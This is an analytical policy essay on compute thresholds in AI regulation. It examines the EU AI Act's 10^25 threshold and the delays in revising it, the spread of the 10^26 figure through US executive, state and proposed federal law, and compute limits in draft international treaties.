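Before reasoning models appeared, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute was a poor predictor of risk. She noted that Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, a model with 22 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. These comparisons are about model size, though, and training a small model can take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough data.

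Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict loss well, but specific abilities often improve irregularly as models grow, and researchers often fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. That makes it hard to predict how many operations it will take for a dangerous ability to appear. Hooker found that neither the EU nor the United States had justified its threshold.

She also argued that two models can have the same training compute even if only one of them has had safety training. Models that cover many languages need more compute, so a threshold may burden them more without making anyone safer. She added that the rules did not explain how to count compute for a system that passes a question through several models in turn.

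Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what compute thresholds were for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, develops this defence into a two-stage system. Every developer above the threshold would have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The government would restrict the model only if the tests found such capabilities. If a whole generation of models passed, officials could raise the threshold. Without some filter, the article argues, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger.

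Under the two-stage defence, compute doesn't need to measure risk, because the tests do that. But the defence works only if dangerous capabilities first appear in models above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI released a much smaller model, o1-mini, alongside o1. O1-mini beat many leading models at maths and coding, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a filter at that level would have missed it. Officials would still have learned about the new method from testing o1 if o1 itself was above the threshold, but specialists disagree about whether it was.

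A compute threshold is therefore easier to defend as an early warning than as a way to cover every dangerous model. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. In response to o1, Transformer suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for answering prompts, or adding a clause to cover models of similar capability, which it admitted was "a bit of a fudge".

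### How the alternatives compare

Heim and Koessler made a rough ranking of possible metrics by the features they value in training compute:

| Metric | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? | Ease of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | medium | high | high | yes | high |
| Capability tests | medium to high | medium | low to medium | no | medium |
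| Compute adjusted for efficiency | medium to high | medium | medium | no | medium |
| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | no | medium |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to commission a definition of frontier models based on them. But small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to test if a dangerous result brought them under the law.

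**Compute adjusted for efficiency**, usually called effective compute, multiplies a model's training compute by the improvement in algorithms since a reference date. With Ho and colleagues' estimate, a run of 10^25 operations using algorithms one year better than the reference would count as 6 × 10^25. Across their full range, it could count as anything from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, a range that would be hard to defend in court. Gundlach and colleagues found the deeper problem that progress can look exponential when researchers compare new algorithms with one older algorithm, and be zero when they compare them with another. Like GWP*, effective compute may track the real target better than the simpler metric, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now.

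**The number of users** shows how many people an accident could affect. The EU already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The number is of little use for a model that someone steals before release or that a company uses only internally.

None of these three could replace training compute as a first filter, because regulators would get the figures too late to require precautions during training. So they don't show that training compute is locked in. Developer spending is a more serious alternative because companies plan their budgets in advance.

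Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Under their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would still cover a company that switched from pre-training to reasoning training, or that ran hundreds of small models together. It could also address dangers that no single model causes, such as a spy stealing the company's research. They expect the spending threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

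Spending does less well on the other criteria. It is an even more indirect sign of risk than compute, and a company could develop a dangerous model for less than a billion dollars. Auditors can check accounts, but someone has to decide which salaries, chips and subsidiaries count as AI research, so there would still be disputes about method. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition depends partly on whether a company's work has the "foreseeable aim" of matching human reasoning, which lawyers could argue about at length.

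Officials also can't use a spending threshold to decide which of a company's models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let some duties depend on a model's properties once the law covers its developer. A law could therefore use spending to choose the companies and training compute to choose among their models.

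## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on in December 2023, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change that number without new legislation. Governments and experts have since urged the Commission to update it, and the largest training runs have grown many times larger. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

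### How Article 51 classifies models

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as AI improves, and a model that met it in 2024 may fall short of it two years later.

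The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the law, includes the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a danger that every chatbot poses would not count. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

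Officials are supposed to assess capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, but these require a finished model. Article 51(2) provides a shortcut by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

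Erben and colleagues expect a company to commit its chips to the main training run a few days to a few weeks before the run begins, and to know at that point that it will pass the threshold. Training then typically takes two to six months, so the Commission should hear about a model well before anyone can test it.

A provider can challenge the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Erben and colleagues point out that this is hard before training, when a provider can only compare its design with existing models. In practice, a company may have to accept the duties before it can contest them.

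The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include test results and how widely people use the model. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation can therefore cover some capabilities that a count of training operations misses, but officials have to justify each designation separately.

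Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider with new reasons can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months. The article also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. The list does not seem to be public yet, so outsiders have to estimate which models are on it.

### What the Commission can change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law by itself, although the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline or schedule for reviews.

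The drafters clearly didn't expect the 10^25 threshold to last. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, says the threshold "should be adjusted over time", in the text reproduced by Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The recital also tells the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, to consult scientists, industry and civil society. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise said the Act "initially" set the threshold at 10^25. At the time, only a handful of companies developed models above it, and training one cost tens of millions of euros.

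The Commission can clearly move the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators alongside it. It can also issue guidelines that clarify how to count training compute. But replacing training compute with a different quantity, such as a developer's spending, would probably require the Parliament and the member governments to amend the Act.

### What the 2025 guidelines added

On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the AI Office bases its enforcement on them, as the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains.

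The guidelines also use training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A draft from earlier that year suggested 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version used 10^23, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). The Commission made this tenfold increase within months, after a public consultation. The number was easier to change than the 10^25 threshold because it had appeared only in a draft.

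A company that modifies someone else's model may also count as a provider if the changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that exceeded this limit could take on a provider's duties, including those for systemic risk. Modifying Llama with 10^25 operations would stay under the limit, even though training a new model with that much computation would reach the Act's threshold.

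The one-third rule spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to large models. But a modification can make a model much more capable without using that much computation. DeepSeek used about a fifth of its R1 model's training compute for post-training, which equals a quarter of the compute used before that stage. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under the one-third limit.

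### How many models are above the threshold

Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 operations by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their estimates across the three dates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, because small differences in growth rates compound quickly. A range this wide is of little use to an official deciding how many people to hire.

Actual counts are almost as uncertain as the forecasts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's data showed more than 30 models above the threshold in May 2026. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions had reported only 12 "notable" models from Epoch AI's database. Developers are unlikely to have released 18 such models in a month, so the two counts probably used different inclusion rules. Many companies also don't disclose their training compute. The true number in spring 2026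 was probably a few dozen, close to the bottom of the forecast range.

The number of companies is smaller, because one company can have several models above the threshold. This number matters for the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, because the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A few dozen models could come from about 15 companies, so their assumption may have held so far.

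### The case for a higher threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the current threshold but would be below the new one. Officials could then concentrate on the few models that might do something new. However, Erben and colleagues also say that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on what the regulator wants to achieve.

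Their argument depends heavily on staffing. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Shortly before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one person for each of the more than 30 models above the threshold. Hiring more people would also solve this problem, without releasing any company from its duties.

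France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a company whose best model used 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer be automatically covered, while the largest American developers would probably be unaffected.

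### The case against raising it

One argument against raising the threshold is that better algorithms make dangerous models possible with fewer operations. A higher threshold would leave more of these models outside the automatic rules, and officials would have to find and designate them one by one.

One side wants the threshold to pick out the most advanced models of the day, so it has to rise as companies train larger ones. The other wants it to cover every model with a given capability, so it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If 10^25 was right for both purposes in December 2023, the table shows where each side would put the threshold three years later, assuming the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year.

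| Purpose of the threshold | Calculation | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the largest models | 10^25 × 4³ to 10^25 × 5³ | 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Cover the same capability | 10^25 ÷ 3³ to 10^25 ÷ 6³ | 4 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^22 |

These are rough extrapolations, especially the second row, because estimates of efficiency gains are uncertain. Even so, the two purposes now require thresholds that differ by more than a factor of 1,000. A threshold in the second row would be close to the 10^23 operations that the guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model, so almost every such model would count as a systemic risk.

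The Act gives some support to both readings. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and it requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. Both provisions suggest that the threshold should rise. But Article 51(3) also lists better algorithms as a reason to amend the threshold, and they are a reason to lower it. The definition carries more weight, because even a dangerous model does not have high-impact capabilities under the Act if it is far behind the most advanced models.

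Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would bring in many old and harmless models unless the Commission added another condition, such as a date of development. They would rather use other parts of the law for smaller models that become dangerous. This makes the power to designate models more important if the threshold rises, since a Commission that raised the number and never designated anything would regulate fewer models.

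The experts' figure of 10^26 was also specific to its time. At growth of four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in 17 to 20 months. A threshold of 10^25 in December 2023 therefore corresponds to 10^26 in mid-2025, about when they finished their work. By the same reasoning, 10^26 was already out of date by December 2026, so the recommendation for regular reviews matters more than the number.

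### Eighteen months without a revision

In July 2025 the Commission seemed ready to update the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that it would brief member governments on its plans on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national officials discuss the Act. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The drafters of the safety chapter also asked the Commission to act, suggesting that it update the threshold, handle companies' challenges faster, use measures other than compute, or announce that enforcement would focus on risks specific to the most advanced models.

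The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify the EU's digital rules. This made sense legally, because the Commission could change the threshold by itself, while the simplification package needed approval from the Parliament and the member governments. But it also meant that the threshold did not benefit from the package's timetable.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the September meeting was then moved to 24 October. That month the Commission's Joint Research Centre announced the collection of expert studies that includes the recommendation of 10^26. The European Commission (2025) said the work had informed its guidelines, but the studies do not represent its official position.

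In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package that covered, among other things, the start date for rules on high-risk AI systems and lighter paperwork for smaller companies. Industry complained that the package left the compute threshold unchanged.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document on plans for 2026 listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the work to postpone. LexisNexis' summary of that report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. It was unclear whether the postponed items would still be adopted that year. If the Commission kept to this plan, it would review the threshold while postponing work on its power to designate models below it.

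*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the following months. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while giving companies legal predictability.

The European Parliament approved a simplification package amending the Act in June 2026, and the member governments followed two weeks later. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amends no article between 50 and 56, so it left unchanged both the threshold in Article 51 and the procedure for challenging it in Article 52. It also added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has the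 original number.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, so it now matters more whether a model is above the threshold.

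In October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by December.

### Delay more than lock-in

The 10^25 threshold is outdated if its purpose is to pick out the most advanced models. A usable alternative with the same unit and counting method has been available since 2025. The Commission can adopt it without a new law, and no country has a long-term target that depends on the old number. These conditions are much more favourable than those facing governments that want to replace GWP100, so the threshold's persistence is better described as delay than as lock-in.

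The Commission has not published a comparison of the options or a decision to keep 10^25, so it is hard to conclude that the delay was a considered choice. It might still be deliberate. With a small staff and a deadline in August 2026, the Commission had good reason to finish its enforcement procedures first. It may also want to see how the first cases go before it decides which models to release from the rules.

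Legal predictability is a weaker excuse for not raising the threshold than for avoiding most other changes. Companies plan their computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, so they need warning of a lower threshold that would bring new duties. A higher threshold would mostly remove duties, so it would not catch anyone unprepared, though it could still be unfair to companies that had already paid to comply.

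So far the delay has probably done little harm. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. This grace period covers many of the older models that critics want to leave out. After it ends, their providers will have to do the same work as the developers of the newest systems, and officials will have more files to read. That makes August 2027 a natural deadline for the Commission to decide, although the law does not set one.

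The Commission could also avoid the decision by leaving the threshold at 10^25 and enforcing the rules only for the most advanced models, much as the safety chapter's drafters suggested. That would save officials' time, but companies with models above the threshold would still have the legal duties and would have to trust that nobody would enforce them. If the Commission did this without announcing it, outsiders could no longer tell from the law which models were being supervised.

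The choice of training compute as the measure is harder to change, because that probably requires legislation. The 2026 amendments took about eight months from proposal to adoption, so such a change is possible when the Commission, the Parliament and the member governments agree. Those amendments kept training compute as the measure. Whether or not anyone considered replacing it, keeping it was defensible, because no alternative is clearly better as a first filter.

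## The threshold of 10^26 operations in American law

The usual compute threshold in American law is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023 as a temporary number, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number is now in laws in California, New York and Illinois, and each state would have to pass a new law to change it.

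### A temporary number

The order required companies to tell the federal government about their most powerful AI models, including how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. The Secretary of Commerce had to define which models this duty covered and update the definition "as needed on a regular basis" (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary issued a definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

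Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed that requires about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

To address a different danger, the order also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training models that could help with cyberattacks. The default threshold was again 10^26 operations, this time combined with the cluster speed. The order does not give a reason for the number in either place or explain how to count operations.

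*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, calls the order, which lasted less than 15 months, "the first living example of a compute threshold".

### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. It applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

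The legislature also treated 10^26 as provisional. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency had to set new compute figures with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old figures would stay in force until it acted.

The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which would only rise with inflation. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a training run needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to cost $100 million. The agency could have exempted models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have added almost none, because the added models would also have had to cost more than $100 million. If better algorithms had made it possible to train a dangerous model for $30 million, the agency could not have brought that model under the law.

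Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then asked a group of experts for advice.

### What the experts advised

The final report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published in June 2025, called early design choices critical because they shape how policy and technology later develop. An earlier draft had acknowledged that thresholds would need updating. It preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based only on the developer. It also suggested judging a threshold by how early a developer can know whether it applies, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

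Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wanted the experts to go further. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which the Institute for Law & AI published as the pair's personal views, called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a law without it may soon stop covering the systems it was written for. Arnold and Bernardo predicted that California's legislators would leave it out unless somebody championed it. Companies worry about sudden changes, legislators worry that an agency will stretch a law on extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, and state agencies may lack the expertise.

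Arnold and Bernardo cited SB 1047 as a warning, writing that its final draft had no updating mechanism except for inflation. That is true of the dollar figures, which would have decided more cases, but the agency would have reset the compute figures every year.

### Three states with one definition

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Newsom's office said it built on the experts' recommendations (Governor of California, 2025). The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report on each new one and tell the state about serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

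SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the agency's power to change it. Under the review clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider the three qualities that the experts listed, but the legislature decides whether to make any change.

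New York began with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a covered one if computing for the new model cost more than $5 million, which buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices.

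Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition almost word for word. To match California, New York also dropped its distillation rule, which had partly closed the gap that distillation leaves in compute counts.

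Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same definition and revenue test, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

| Text | Compute figure | Money test | Computation counted | Who can change the definition | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | none | not specified | Secretary of Commerce, regularly | October 2023 to January 2025 |
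| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | training; large-scale fine-tuning has its own limit of 3 × 10^25 | state agency, yearly from 2027 (compute figures only) | vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | revenue over $500 million for the main duties | original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
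| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26, or distillation from such a model | computing cost over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | not specified; the cost test counts only the final training run | legislature; no review required | 19 March 2026; amended eight days later |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | same as SB 53 | same as SB 53 | legislature; yearly reports from 2028 may recommend changes | 1 January 2027 |
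| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | same as SB 53 | same as SB 53 | legislature; yearly reports from 2029 may recommend changes | 1 January 2027; main duties from 2028 |

The date for Illinois comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The review clause got weaker as other states copied it. California's Department of Technology must examine the definitions every year against a list of criteria. In New York and Illinois, officials need only include "recommended updates", if any, in a general report. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, a separate bill, would have required a state department to review the definitions, but it went back to a Senate committee in May 2026.

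### The same number with a different count

The three states did improve the counting method by including later training as well as the first stage. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The first stage alone is under the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. This rule matters more as developers put more computation into reasoning training.

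The threshold should not apply to small companies that adapt other people's models. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24 more, the result counts as a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer requires the company itself to have used, or plan to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so the start-up is probably exempt.

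None of the states copied the order's lower threshold for biological data. Their laws apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, which probably excludes even a very large model trained only on genetic sequences. Yet all three laws list assistance with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks they are meant to address.

The revenue test addresses only one of the threshold's weaknesses, by sparing smaller companies the heaviest duties as falling computing costs bring them above 10^26 operations. It does not extend the laws to capable models below that number, because a developer must exceed the compute threshold before its revenue matters. For example, a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

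California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### The number in Congress

In July 2026 a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and counts them much as the states do. The bill applies only to developers whose models meet this training compute threshold, and it sets their duties according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The main duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and the strictest begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

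The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise any of these thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and give companies at least 180 days' notice of a change.

The official could not lower a threshold, however. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the number, but if the official concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

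An earlier federal bill would have kept more control with Congress. It would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new compute definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This was stricter than the 1997 law on computer exports, which let the President raise the MTOPS level after a report and a waiting period.

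The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have overridden much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December 2026 that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Congress could therefore pass any of the three without removing 10^26 from state law.

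### Why drafters kept the figure

The best-supported explanation is that states wanted their laws to match. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version of New York's law covers the same models as California's. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois modelled its law on the other two to help build a national framework out of state laws, since Congress had not passed one. A company active in all three states can count its computing operations once to check whether it meets the threshold in each.

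This explains New York and Illinois better than it explains California, which had no other state to match. SB 1047's sponsor introduced it in February 2024, about three months after the executive order. Copying the order's number let companies use a figure they already had to calculate for the federal government, and it spared legislators from defending a threshold of their own. That is a plausible motive, but the bill does not state it.

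Lack of time may have played a part in New York, where negotiations ran late. It is a poor explanation for SB 53, which California passed almost two years after the order and three months after the experts' final report.

There is little evidence that drafters thought 10^26 was the right number. None of the laws gives a technical reason for it, and Hooker pointed out in 2024 that the federal government had not justified it. Under both the order and SB 1047, officials were expected to replace it. Specialists who support compute thresholds mostly defend using training compute as a first filter, rather than any particular limit. The number has also stayed the same when the rule around it changed. SB 1047 covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, whereas an Illinois General Assembly bill on developers' liability covers models that meet either condition.

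### From one official to three legislatures

In October 2023, 10^26 operations was probably more than any released model had used in training, so the executive order gave the government advance notice of the next generation of models. If the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since then, an equivalent threshold would now be about 6 × 10^27 to 10^28. The state laws still cover the leading developers, but also models well behind the frontier.

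So far this has been a small burden. A large developer already has to publish a safety plan because of its best model, and each older or smaller model above 10^26 operations adds only another report when the company releases it. Large developers therefore have little reason to lobby for a higher number. The gap below the threshold could do more harm, but the people it would put at risk don't know that they are at risk and are unlikely to organise.

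Copying has made the number harder to change, which is the self-reinforcing effect that Arthur described. Under the order, one cabinet secretary could have replaced it. Now California, New York and Illinois would each have to pass a law, and each has less reason to act alone. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a company with a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations would gain little, because it would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. If California lowered its threshold, the new duties would apply there at once, but its law would no longer match its neighbours' and companies would object.

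State legislation also directs reviewers to federal standards. SB 1047 directed the state agency to take federal thresholds into account, which at the time meant the executive order's 10^26 operations. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with 10^26 in it, the department would have a legal reason to recommend keeping the number, even though federal officials first adopted it as a stopgap.

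It is too soon to call the number locked in. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Legislatures can also act quickly. New York replaced its definition about three months after the governor signed it, although the governor and legislators had largely settled that change beforehand. The first test will be the report from California's Department of Technology, due by 1 January 2027. If it recommends a different threshold and the legislature keeps 10^26 because New York and Illinois use it, the case for lock-in will be much stronger.

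## Compute limits in proposed AI treaties

Governments do not appear to have adopted any AI treaty with a compute limit. In April 2026, Ansari found that international proposals of this kind were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The limits exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners, most of which set lower thresholds than domestic laws do. Some drafts would ban training above the limit outright, so an error in the metric would have larger consequences.

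### A ban above 10^24 operations

The most detailed draft comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to threaten human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work on it, possibly for decades. The draft sets these limits:

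| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | no oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | banned |
| Above 10^23, for post-training or any further training of a model older than the treaty | banned |

To train a model in the monitored band, a developer would have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of how many operations the training would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions to the limits for safe uses such as medical technology.

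The draft also specifies how to count operations on numbers of different lengths, which many compute rules leave open. An operation on 8-bit numbers does less work than one on 16-bit numbers. Inspectors would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher. A developer who used 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers therefore couldn't halve the total by converting it to 16-bit operations.

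Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that size to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, it would be easy to pass the lower limit of 10^22 operations on an unmonitored group, which would take about a week, but hard to pass the upper limit of 10^24, which would take two years.

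The draft would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Under other compute rules, officials have to change the limit when algorithms improve, but Scher and colleagues would try to stop the improvement so that the same limit keeps corresponding to the same capability. They assume that without the restrictions, the number of operations needed for a given capability would fall threefold a year. The largest group of chips that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers.

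They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such restrictions may also fail, because a small team can work on an algorithm without many chips, and a single discovery such as the transformer can equal about two years of ordinary progress.

### The reasons for the numbers

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly but, like other supporters of compute thresholds, they chose to limit training compute, which is known before training. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

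The ban therefore starts slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. MIRI acknowledges that the number is a gamble that 10^24 operations won't be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts.

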